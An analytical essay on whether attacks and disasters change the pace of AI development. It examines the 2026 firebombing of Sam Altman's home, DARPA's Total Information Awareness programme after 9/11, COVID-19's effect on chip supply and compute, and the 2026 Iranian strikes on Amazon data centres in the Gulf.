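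A few leading companies do much of the most advanced AI work, so a single attack on one of them could harm someone more important to the field than an attack on a university laboratory would. But these companies can pay for guards and hire replacements far more easily than a university can.

### What the attacks may have changed

An attack of this size could affect AI development by frightening staff, making companies more secretive, discrediting peaceful campaigners or delaying the technology. There is some evidence of fear among staff and damage to campaigners' credibility, but much weaker evidence of increased secrecy or delay.

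After the attack on Altman, Axios reported growing concern in Silicon Valley about further violence and copycats. OpenAI's staff had already been through the November lockdown, and the document in the Altman case gave addresses for people at several companies. Altman published a photograph of his partner and child, hoping it would discourage another attack. But frightened people usually keep going to work, and there is no evidence that researchers left the industry because of the attack. If some did leave, the effect on risk would depend on who they were, because a company that lost its most cautious researchers could become more dangerous even if its work slowed slightly.

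Altman's home already had guards, who reportedly put out the fire before firefighters arrived (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*). More guards and stronger doors would have little effect on how AI turns out. Secrecy about research would matter more, because outsiders can only check safety work that they can see. A company worried about its employees' safety could plausibly stop naming the people who work on a system or discourage them from speaking in public. But nobody has shown that the April attack led to such secrecy, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons for secrecy anyway.

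Attacks could also lead to securitisation, in which officials come to see AI companies as national assets under attack. This may make officials less willing to regulate the companies. In the federal announcement of the charges, an FBI official promised to protect the "nation's innovation leaders" and the companies that drive the economy. But one press release is weak evidence, and federal prosecutors would probably have used similar language about an attack on a bank.

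**Discredit.** The attack caused trouble for groups that want to slow AI down peacefully. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems and rejects lawbreaking. Two former PauseAI participants who favoured civil disobedience founded Stop AI in 2024. Goldman reports that both groups condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member.

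He had, however, used both groups' online forums. PauseAI said that he posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years and that none explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to Stop AI, he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. Both groups had an interest in distancing themselves from him, but their accounts suggest that he found little encouragement on the forums.

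Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought it better to engage with such groups than to dismiss them, because people become more resentful when nobody listens to them.

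The belief that AI could cause human extinction may move a few unstable people to violence and still be true, in which case warning about the danger remains necessary. Altman asked for calmer rhetoric and tactics while accepting that fear of AI was justified. If people respond by avoiding any mention of extinction, governments may hear less about a danger that many researchers take seriously.

The firebombing has clearly harmed the groups, though so far the harm looks modest. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and ended up answering questions about it. One of Stop AI's leaders said that some members were anxious about being associated with the group. Goldman also describes a Stop AI co-founder's arrest for allegedly breaking a court order to stay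 away from OpenAI. That arrest was in December 2025 and followed his own protests, so it is not evidence that the authorities restricted peaceful groups because of the firebombing.

Psychology experiments suggest a similar conclusion. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Orazani and colleagues combined studies in which people read news stories about protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Peaceful protest raised support modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protest had an average effect close to zero, and the data were compatible with a small effect in either direction. So violence may lose the support that peaceful protest would have won, without turning the public against the cause. However, the experiments measured readers' opinions, and a politician deciding whether to meet a campaign group may react more strongly to violence.

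The firebombing damaged a gate but destroyed no computers and injured no researchers. There is no evidence that it delayed any AI system.

### Why individual violence would not stop AI

Weiss-Blatt names Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and one of the best-known advocates of a ban on superintelligence, among those whose warnings could drive people to extremes. In an essay published after the attack, Yudkowsky argued that such violence would be unlikely to help, even if an attack succeeded and the danger is as great as the attacker believes.

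One argument against such attacks is that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so only a worldwide halt to AI development would protect anyone. Killing an executive or ruining a company would not cause such a halt, because the board would appoint a successor, researchers would find new jobs, and rival companies would buy the chips. Shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay the deaths, but it would not prevent 5% of them.

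Yudkowsky thinks an international treaty could work instead, by placing the specialised chips used for advanced AI in a limited number of supervised data centres. Governments would have to be willing to enforce it, with conventional military force as a last resort. He regards this as very different from vigilante violence, because people and governments can learn what a law forbids and avoid punishment by obeying it. Random attacks frighten everyone and lose the public sympathy that a treaty would need.

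The argument that a killed leader would be replaced is strong, but it shows only that an attack would not delay AI for long. A new chief executive might be more careful or more reckless than the old one, so a killing could still change the outcome. Nobody could know beforehand which it would be, and a company in shock after a murder seems unlikely to become more careful.

Violence against AI companies and researchers would probably do more harm than good even if it caused some delay, and murder would be wrong even if the benefits were greater. A short delay might be valuable at the right moment, but an attacker would have little idea when that was. Repeated attacks might drive people out of the industry, but police and intelligence services would probably step in long before most researchers left. A sustained campaign would also give governments a reason to treat the industry's critics as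 a security threat.

Yudkowsky applies part of the same reasoning to peaceful local action, arguing that banning data centres in one place would not stop a superintelligence built in another. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because a local ban, unlike a firebombing, can be a step towards a national law and then a treaty.

### Chip production

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay named after the long-running trend for computer chips to become cheaper and more powerful, Gwern considers whether hardware might be harder to replace than people. The essay concludes that governments could hold back chip production but small groups such as terrorists could not. Gwern was mainly interested in delaying brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) and did not try to prove that a delay would be good.

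The economic part of the argument is that if governments withdrew subsidies from the chip industry or regulated it heavily, small producers could not replace the lost output at anything like the same price. A leading chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2017 one manufacturer expected its next to cost about $20 billion. Only companies that sell enormous numbers of chips can recover that cost. Manufacturers also generally make a product better and more cheaply as they make more of it.

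Gwern also answers the objection that chip progress must be hard to stop because it has continued for more than 60 years. For most of that time, governments paid to speed it up, so the record is poor evidence of how well it would continue if they tried to slow it down.

A more serious objection is that markets replace lost capacity. When supply falls, prices rise, so competitors expand, customers use older chips for longer and investors fund new factories. Demand for AI chips is so high that any lost output would be well worth replacing. This is a good reason to doubt that terrorists could reduce the supply for long, which supports half of Gwern's conclusion.

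This objection is less convincing against the other half, because a government can forbid the replacement as well. A single government could forbid it only within its own reach, and other countries might respond by subsidising their own factories. Gwern therefore has global regulation in mind, which would require much the same cooperation between governments as Yudkowsky's treaty. Governments can also interrupt the supply of computing power without meaning to slow AI down, most obviously by going to war.

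## The September 11 attacks and government research on AI

If governments have far more power over technology than terrorists do, an attack should change technology mainly through how governments react. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a good test of this. The hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people but did no noticeable damage to computer research. Tony Tether, the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that had funded much of the early work on AI, sent everyone home for the day and answered the phones himself. He described this in one of two interviews that DARPA recorded in 2007 and 2009.

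The US government spent heavily on technology after the September 11 attacks, but that alone does not show that the attacks caused the spending. Officials often use a crisis to pay for something they already wanted, so the effect of the attacks depends on how much of this work would have gone ahead anyway.

### Total Information Awareness

DARPA's main response was a programme called Total Information Awareness (TIA). Its designers reasoned that terrorists have to book flights, rent cars and apply for visas, and that software might find a suspicious pattern in the records before an attack. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that TIA was meant to search whole databases for patterns before picking out individuals to investigate. Most of the databases belonged to private companies and might have contained records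 from most Americans' everyday lives.

Tether said that DARPA would not have started TIA without the attacks. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, explained the idea to Tether, and a senior Pentagon official soon approved it. In January 2002, DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office with Poindexter in charge.

Much of the office's work predated the attacks. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) dates the agency's research on information technology against such threats to 1996. The former colleague who first told Tether about the programme said DARPA had been trying to start it a couple of years earlier.

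The budget shows more clearly what was new. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a March 2003 briefing for Congress. They cover every project the new office managed, including those that began before it existed.

| Type of work | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching and analysing data | 29.2 | 38.2 | 53.0 |
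| Machine translation | 36.5 | 35.8 | 35.5 |
| Tools for senior decision-makers | 14.4 | 23.5 | 39.5 |
| Protecting military information | 0.0 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| Total | 80.0 | 99.5 | 137.5 |

The government's 2001 budget year ended that September, so the first column shows DARPA's spending before the attacks could have affected it. For 2003, DARPA requested $57.5 million more. Projects that had received nothing in 2001 made up $48 million of the increase, including $11 million for a new database project and $10 million for joining the tools into a single system. But about two-thirds of the 2003 request was for work that DARPA was already funding in 2001. The attacks may not explain all the growth, because the administration drew up its 2002 budget before they happened.

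Machine translation was the part of this work closest to today's AI, and its budget fell slightly. Tether recalled that the attacks made language research prominent, and said that war had driven progress on translation devices. If so, the boost probably came after 2003 and resulted more from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq than from TIA.

### How Congress ended TIA, and what survived

TIA became a public scandal in late 2002. The columnist William Safire called it "the supersnoop's dream", in a passage reprinted in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. Poindexter's central role in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s made people trust the programme even less. Early in 2003, Congress threatened to cut off funding unless the administration explained the programme in detail. DARPA sent its explanation in May and renamed the programme Terrorism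 Information Awareness.

The Washington Times (2003) reported that in July the White House urged senators not to block TIA, calling it "an important potential tool in the war on terrorism". Poindexter resigned in August. In September, Congress ended TIA's funding and ordered DARPA to close the office immediately. Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) reports that the Senate voted 95 to 0, but the $368 billion bill funded the whole Defense Department, so the vote does not show how many senators objected to TIA.

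The law left a large exception. According to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), DARPA could keep a few projects, such as translation and war-gaming. Intelligence agencies could also continue to develop tools for foreign intelligence under a classified part of the budget. They could use those tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or for intelligence work conducted entirely overseas or directed entirely at people who were not US citizens.

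In National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), the reporter Shane Harris used documents and unnamed intelligence sources to trace two of the most important parts to a research group housed at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications:

- **The prototype system** that tied the tools together became "Basketball". The consulting firm Hicks & Associates had won a $19 million contract to build it in late 2002, and it had funding until at least September 2004.
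- **Genoa II**, which built software to help analysts anticipate attacks, became "Topsail". A contractor received $3.7 million for it as late as October 2005, but by early 2006 the government was cancelling it for lack of funds.

The work may have survived partly because people had a stake in it. Brian Sharkey, an executive at Hicks, had helped Poindexter pitch TIA to the Pentagon. After Congress acted, he told subcontractors that a new sponsor would let them continue much of their work.

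Nobody has shown that the NSA used these tools to spy on Americans. The agency was eavesdropping without warrants on people in the United States whom it linked to terrorists abroad. Poindexter's former deputy said the eavesdropping was not part of his office's research, but that he could not speak for what the NSA did separately. When a senator asked in 2006 whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies, the directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know. A former NSA director offered to answer in a closed session.

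The National Research Council concluded that Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and weakened the debate about its limits. Its account of the transfer relied on Harris, so it is not independent confirmation. The council also described the loss of TIA-funded research on a "privacy appliance", which stopped when the funding ended. The device would have sat between analysts and private data, hidden the identities of ordinary people and kept a permanent record of each search.

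Without the attacks, DARPA would probably have kept most of the older projects going, but it would have struggled to justify combining them into a system that searched ordinary people's private records. The government remained interested in such methods after TIA ended. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) drew attention to NIMD, another data-analysis programme that continued.

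### Software assistants and driverless cars

DARPA's other major project of the time did much more for AI and had little to do with terrorism. The Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) was meant to produce software that could manage a busy person's work, learn from experience and cope with surprises. In July 2003, DARPA (2003) announced $22 million for the first phase of a project called CALO at the research institute SRI, and $7 million for a similar one at Carnegie Mellon University. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, the whole five-year programme involved $150 million and more than 300 researchers. SRI used the work to create Siri, which became a separate company in 2007. Apple bought it in 2010.

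DARPA launched the wider initiative behind PAL in 2002, but the timing alone does not show that the attacks led to Siri. The officials in charge gave other reasons for the initiative at the time. In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, Brachman and Lemnios (2002) argued that computer systems had become too complicated for people to understand and maintain, and that faster hardware and advances in neuroscience made it a good time to try again. They did not mention terrorism, even though an agency asking for money a year after the attacks had a strong incentive to do so.

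DARPA had also wanted such assistants for decades. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) traces the idea to the 1960s and describes an attempt in the 1980s to build one for fighter pilots. Brachman ran the office responsible for PAL, so this is partly an insider's history, but the earlier projects did exist. DARPA also hoped that PAL would let commanders manage with smaller staffs, which would have been attractive with or without the attacks. PAL would therefore probably have gone ahead in some form without them.

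The attacks may still have affected AI research in less direct ways. Tether had planned to stay at DARPA for two or three years but became so involved in the response that he stayed for nearly eight, a period that covered all of PAL. Another director might have had different priorities. Tether also said that universities became anxious when fewer foreign students came after the attacks. He gave no figures, but a lasting drop would matter in a field that depends on researchers from abroad.

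The backlash against TIA could have done more damage, including to AI research that had nothing to do with the programme. Tether said that he "almost lost the Agency", because some members of Congress wanted to put tight controls on DARPA. He credited the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars, with saving it. In 2004, no car got further than nine miles, but the next year several finished a desert course of 132 miles. The leader of the winning team later started Google's self-driving car project. Tether may have exaggerated the danger to DARPA, and he said that he had not started the race to repair its reputation.

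### Palantir and the data-analysis business

Private companies also responded to the attacks. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded Palantir in 2003. Thiel had been chief executive of the payments company PayPal, where investigators used software to find fraud by connecting scattered records, and Palantir's founders thought intelligence analysts could find terrorists in a similar way. The CIA's venture capital fund, In-Q-Tel, invested about $2 million, and intelligence agencies became early customers. By 2020, Palantir had annual revenue of about $1.1 billion, more than half of it from governments.

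Without the attacks, the founders might have sold fraud software to banks or not started a company at all. But someone else would probably have sold data analysis to intelligence agencies, because the CIA had already set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 to find useful technology companies. The attacks seem to have made the market larger, made it develop sooner, and helped determine which company did best in it.

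Palantir shows that companies as well as governments react to attacks, although in this case government demand made the business attractive. It also shows that surveillance is different from AI progress. For most of its history, Palantir's software organised data for human analysts, while researchers elsewhere made the advances that led to today's AI. Palantir became important for AI later, when armed forces began to get access to AI through it, as with its Maven system in the 2026 war on Iran.

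The September 11 attacks greatly changed surveillance and who profited from it, but had a much smaller and less certain effect on AI. This fits the idea that terrorism changes technology mainly through governments. It also suggests that governments spend most on whatever seems likely to prevent the next attack, which in 2001 did not include general research on AI.

### What a similar attack could do now

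Advanced AI would be much harder to ignore after an attack today than it was in 2001. Frightened legislators could pass emergency powers within weeks, as Congress did with the Patriot Act, which President Bush signed on 26 October 2001. Officials would look for existing plans, as Tether did. They might then classify AI research, restrict access to the most capable models and tell companies what to build.

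Taking control would be harder than it was with TIA, because DARPA was paying for that research, whereas companies now pay for most advanced AI. But American security agencies already take a close interest in AI. In December 2026, the NSA (2026) published a joint statement with two other government bodies that described AI as driving "the most significant and rapid technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution". The agencies' involvement might make the reaction to an attack faster. The attack would also change less, since some of this control may be coming anyway.

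State control could make the outcome worse by reducing outside scrutiny, which can catch dangerous behaviour that a developer has missed. Alignment research could suffer the same fate as the privacy appliance if a project's new managers regarded it as optional. TIA, however, was largely unclassified at first, and Poindexter described it in public speeches. Its main parts disappeared from public view only after Congress tried to stop them, so a badly designed ban on an AI project might also push it into secrecy.

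State control could also concentrate power. Some senators told Tether that they worried more about the government holding personal data than about companies holding it, because only a government can take away a person's liberty. A government with sole control of advanced AI would have a much greater advantage over its citizens than TIA could have given it. State control could also alarm rival states into racing to develop advanced AI.

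State control could also help. The leading AI companies cannot reliably keep out hackers who work for other governments, and intelligence agencies know a great deal about stopping them. A government might also delay the release of a dangerous model that a company would have sold, but development might not slow, and the government might use the model itself in the meantime. DARPA created Poindexter's office partly to get new tools to users faster, and the office was soon testing them with military intelligence analysts.

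The 2001 case best supports the worry about scrutiny. It offers little evidence about whether governments would guard advanced AI well or release it slowly, because TIA never produced anything comparable. Wartime state projects are a closer parallel on those questions. The evidence also comes from only one case, in a country with an active press and a legislature willing to defy the president. Another government might have met no resistance.

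Even in that case, Congress closed Poindexter's office about 20 months after it opened, and Harris reported where the main parts had gone more than two years after that. The decisive period may last only about a year and a half, so if an attack led to a secret AI project near the start of it, the important choices might be made before anyone outside the government could challenge them.

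## The COVID-19 pandemic and the pace of AI

The COVID-19 pandemic killed far more people than any terrorist attack, and it came during a period of rapid AI progress. In PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 13.3 to 16.6 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, so they include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. A rival study, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, put the figure at 18.2 million. The newest figures, in WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), imply about 14 million for those two years and give 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023. By any of these estimates, the pandemic killed about 0.2% of the world's population in its first two years.

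The pandemic was something like a natural experiment on whether a global disaster slows AI down, but it had no control group because it reached every country that matters to AI. The best available comparison is between AI's growth during the pandemic and the trends before and after. Even if growth stayed on trend, it could have been faster without the pandemic.

The result was hard to predict. In July 2020, *The Impact of COVID-19 on the ML Research Field* (Hwang, 2020) set out three scenarios. The recession might cause a new "AI winter", a sharp decline in funding and research. Tighter budgets might instead shift researchers' attention away from fairness and ethics. Or the pandemic might increase demand for AI, as businesses automated work to protect themselves against future outbreaks. What happened was closest to the third scenario.

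### Which chips ran short

The worldwide chip shortage was the most obvious threat to AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) drew on answers from more than 150 companies that made or bought chips. Buyers' median demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. The typical buyer's stock of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days' supply to less than five. Some carmakers had to stop production and send workers home.

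But the worst shortages were of older kinds of chip. They included microcontrollers that run simple functions in cars and medical devices, analog chips for tasks such as managing power, and optoelectronic chips for sensors. Chipmakers label their manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes. The scarce chips came from processes labelled 40 nanometres or more, while the A100, the leading AI chip of the time, came from a 7-nanometre process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A factory built for one kind of process cannot simply switch to the other, so a carmaker could run out of chips while AI companies still received theirs.

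AI chips were affected to some extent. Tom's Hardware's *GPU Shortages Hit Nvidia's Data Center Business* reports that an executive at Nvidia, which designs the A100, expected catching up with demand to take several months. He attributed this to excitement about a new product, an explanation that suited him as a seller. According to CRN's *Nvidia CEO*, Jensen Huang acknowledged in early 2021 that the company was short of supply, but said that the shortage mainly affected chips for video games. He said that data-centre customers who planned ahead with Nvidia should not have a problem.

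Students and small laboratories probably had more trouble getting chips than companies that could order thousands directly from Nvidia. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey that found graphics chips selling in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price in 2021. It also quotes an analyst who said that users of rented chips had to queue for machines that had previously stood idle.

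Nvidia's sales are consistent with this. In the quarter that ended in January 2021, its data-centre revenue was 97% higher than a year earlier. Part of that increase came from Mellanox, a networking company Nvidia had bought during the year, but sales of data-centre computing products alone rose by 45%. In 2021, the main year of the shortage, data-centre revenue grew by 59% to $10.2 billion, according to Counterpoint Research.

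The pandemic was only one cause of the chip shortage. Before 2020, manufacturers already had difficulty getting equipment to make older chips, and electric cars and 5G networks were increasing demand. People working from home then bought more electronics, while outbreaks closed some factories. Fires, winter storms and energy shortages closed others. Sevilla and colleagues also cite the trade war between the United States and China as a cause. Without the virus, there would probably still have been a shortage, but a milder one.

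The chip industry also kept its factories running at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 to the end of 2021, which the U.S. Department of Commerce calls incredibly high for machinery that needs regular maintenance. The pandemic could have harmed AI most in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Taiwan had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021.

### Money, people and demand

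Total investment in AI grew by 40% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, compared with about 12% the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021). That total includes mergers and other large deals, which vary a lot from year to year. Funding for AI start-ups grew more slowly, by 9.3%, up from 5.7%. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, about half of companies said that the pandemic had not affected their investment in AI, 27% said that it had increased it, and slightly fewer said that they had cut back.

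The increase was partly a response to the pandemic. Investment in AI for drug discovery reached $13.8 billion, 4.5 times the 2019 figure. Low interest rates and government support for the economy also helped. For a disaster, the pandemic was unusually good for the industry because it kept people indoors with working internet connections and money to spend. Online shopping, video calls and cloud computing grew suddenly, which made the large technology companies that were the main buyers of AI chips richer.

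However, the pandemic seems to have slowed the spread of AI in some ordinary businesses, without slowing the companies that were developing it. Fortune's *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020* (2021) describes a survey in which 35% of businesses were evaluating or testing AI, almost the same share as the year before. The survey had three times as many respondents as in 2019, so the two years are hard to compare, but an executive at the publisher that ran it also knew of companies that had delayed projects to save money. Advertised AI jobs in the United States fell from about 325,000 to about 300,000, the first drop on record, while hiring grew in other countries.

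Lockdowns were also easier for AI researchers than for most scientists. People who train AI models already used remote computers and could do so from home, while a biologist needs a laboratory. The main conferences moved online, where more people could attend. Hwang had worried about travel and visas, and in June 2020 the US government suspended many new work visas for the rest of the year. Fewer meetings in person may have led to fewer new collaborations, which Hwang proposed to track by counting pairs of researchers who published together for the first time. Such a loss could take years to show and would be hard to trace to the pandemic.

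### Compute before, during and after

If the pandemic had seriously slowed AI, the supply of computing power should have grown more slowly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates the combined computing power of Nvidia's AI chips every quarter. The growth rates below compare the last quarter of each year with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Year | Growth in total computing power of Nvidia AI chips |
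|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.1 times |
| 2020 | 2.5 times |
| 2021 | 2.4 times |
| 2022 | 2.6 times |

The differences are too small to show that the pandemic helped. But there is no sign of a dip, even in 2021, when carmakers were short of chips.

It is harder to tell what happened to the compute used to train individual models. Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 important AI systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Compute for the largest models seemed to grow more slowly, doubling about every ten months from late 2015 to early 2022. Their paper lists the chip shortage as one possible reason, along with the difficulty of building huge computing clusters, limited budgets and the chance that companies were keeping their largest models secret.

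Later data make the shortage an unlikely explanation. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by Epoch AI, used three times as many estimates and also found a slowdown among the largest models, but dated it to around 2018. The uncertainty range, October 2016 to August 2019, falls entirely before the pandemic. After the slowdown, compute for these models still grew about fourfold each year.

Another slowdown fits the dates better. The compute used for the largest language models grew less quickly after about mid-2020, when the pandemic might have started to affect new projects. But Epoch AI's explanation is that language models had started small and grew unusually fast until they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. This seems right, because a temporary shock should have caused a dip and then a recovery. Instead, growth settled at about fivefold a year, and in November 2026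 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave that as the average since 2020.

Comparing two of OpenAI's models is a simpler check. The company released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so it developed GPT-4 almost entirely during the pandemic and the chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ calculations to train and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵. Training compute therefore grew about 67-fold in 2.8 years, or 4.5-fold a year. If it had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3 onwards, it would have reached GPT-4's level about three months later than it did, and at fivefold a year, about two months earlier.

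These figures are too imprecise to rule out that the pandemic delayed AI developers by a few months, but a delay of years is much less plausible. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even the estimates labelled "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three for any one model, which is equivalent to about nine months of growth.

### What lasted

The pandemic's effect on policy lasted longer than the chip shortage. The clearest example is the US CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. It provided about $52 billion for the chip industry, including $39 billion to subsidise factories. In January 2022, the US Department of Commerce had urged Congress to approve the money, citing its finding that the main problem was a lack of factories.

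Members of Congress introduced the original subsidy bill in June 2020, before the shortage became an argument for it. Congress approved the programme at the start of 2021 but did not fund it. Its supporters were worried about competition with China and dependence on Taiwan. The shortage gave them a better argument, because voters could see that cars were hard to buy. The shortage probably made the law pass sooner and perhaps made it larger, but a similar law might well have passed anyway.

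A shortage of car parts helped justify the factory subsidies, but Congress reserved only $2 billion of them for older kinds of chip. Much more went to companies making the most advanced chips, and this money helped pay for factories that could make AI chips. These factories took years to build. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020, and it began making Nvidia's newest AI chips only in 2025. The subsidies could not have affected AI progress during the pandemic, but they may increase the supply of chips in the years when advanced AI arrives.

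Private companies would have expanded even without the law. The industry had never spent more than $115 billion a year on factories and equipment before 2021, when spending was on course to reach nearly $150 billion. Chipmakers and their customers also became more willing to pay for spare stock. Chip factories seem to have held more gases and other materials than before, which helped when war disrupted helium supplies in 2026. Another reason for these larger stocks was Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which threatened the factories' supply of neon.

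Worse relations between the United States and China may matter most for AI risk, because any agreement to slow AI down would need both countries to take part. The two governments blamed each other for the pandemic, and China's borders stayed largely closed for almost three years, so officials and researchers had few chances to meet. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

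Most of this conflict was under way before the COVID-19 pandemic. The trade war began in 2018, and the United States restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. American officials justified the 2022 restrictions mainly by China's military use of the technology. The pandemic probably made cooperation harder and confrontation more popular, but there is no good way to measure how much. If it did raise AI risk, it more likely did so by worsening this conflict than by changing the supply of chips.

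### Why a worse pandemic could be different

The number of deaths from COVID-19 was a poor guide to its effect on AI. The pandemic was large enough to disrupt an industry, but AI developers kept their chips, electricity, staff and funding. A smaller disaster that took away any one of these could slow AI more.

COVID-19 had only a tiny effect on the pace of AI, but a pandemic ten times as deadly could have more than ten times the effect. Most people who died of COVID-19 were old, and many had already retired. The 1918 influenza pandemic, however, killed an unusually large number of young adults. If a new disease did the same and was much deadlier, technicians might refuse to go to work even where governments ordered factories to stay open, and production could stop even if few chip engineers had died.

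A stoppage could then spread from suppliers to their customers. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce warned that if an overseas chip plant closed for two or three weeks, a customer with three to five days of stock might have to close too. Chipmakers depend on their own suppliers in a similar way, and larger stocks would help them through a disruption lasting a few weeks but not one lasting a year. If the world's Nvidia computing power would otherwise have kept growing at its average rate since 2019, a year without any new Nvidia chips would leave it at about 43% of the level it would have reached.

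Electricity would be an even more basic problem. People could work from home in 2020 because power stations and networks kept running, and data centres would be useless without them. AI developers also depend more on construction now than they did then, and construction can't be done from home. The largest data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. At the extreme, a pandemic that destroyed civilisation would delay advanced AI by generations.

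A delay of a few months would have made little difference in 2020, but it could matter during a decisive period that lasts only a year and a half. The delay might not make AI safer, because a severe pandemic would also increase demand for AI. In the McKinsey survey, four times as many companies in health care and pharmaceuticals increased their AI investment as reduced it. Governments facing a much deadlier disease would want AI to design vaccines and do the work of people who were sick or afraid to leave home. They might be right to use it, but they would have strong reasons to deploy new systems before anyone had tested them properly.

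## The 2026 war on Iran: data centres, helium and military use of AI

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The war has killed far fewer people than COVID-19 did, but it has affected AI more directly. Iran damaged data centres belonging to one of the world's largest computing companies. The fighting also cut off much of the world's helium supply, which chip factories need. The US military reportedly used a leading AI model to help plan its attacks.

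### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power to other organisations. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

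Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. This does not fit well with RUSI's account, in which only debris hit that site, though RUSI thinks Iran very probably meant to hit the two data centres in the UAE. Another Iranian news agency soon published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

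The US military runs some of its work on AWS, but RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings handled any of it. It is not publicly known whether the attacks interrupted military work. Iran also had an economic motive. Gulf states have spent years presenting themselves as safe places for foreign investment, and damaged data centres make that harder to believe. If the motive was mainly economic, AI data centres in any country allied with the United States could become targets in a future war, whether or not armed forces use them.

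At first the damage seemed modest. On 19 March, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that the war had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres and that operators had moved their major work elsewhere. Amazon's share price had risen since the attacks. Some analysts expected customers to pay for storage in more places to avoid depending on one.

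In July, Iran said it had hit two Amazon data centres in Bahrain with missiles, and satellite images showed damage there. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that are supposed to keep working if another group fails. In September, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS said the damage there had spread across several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). AWS gave customers no recovery date.

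The damage seriously affected Amazon's customers in the Gulf but had little effect on AI development. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and nothing suggests that any leading AI developer was training its main models in the damaged buildings. The attacks would matter more if they stopped companies from building the much larger data centres planned for the region.

### Whether the Gulf's AI projects will go ahead

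*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), an analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington, reports that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan to build 8 to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity for AI. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners on a campus in Abu Dhabi that may eventually reach five gigawatts.

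Soliman argues that Iran failed to frighten investors because the reasons for building in the Gulf have not changed. The region has cheap energy and governments willing to invest for decades. It is also close to users in South Asia and East Africa, which reduces the delay when they use AI systems. In early May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

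Soliman also thinks the Gulf states can defend their data centres, and supports this with figures for Iran's attacks up to 6 May:

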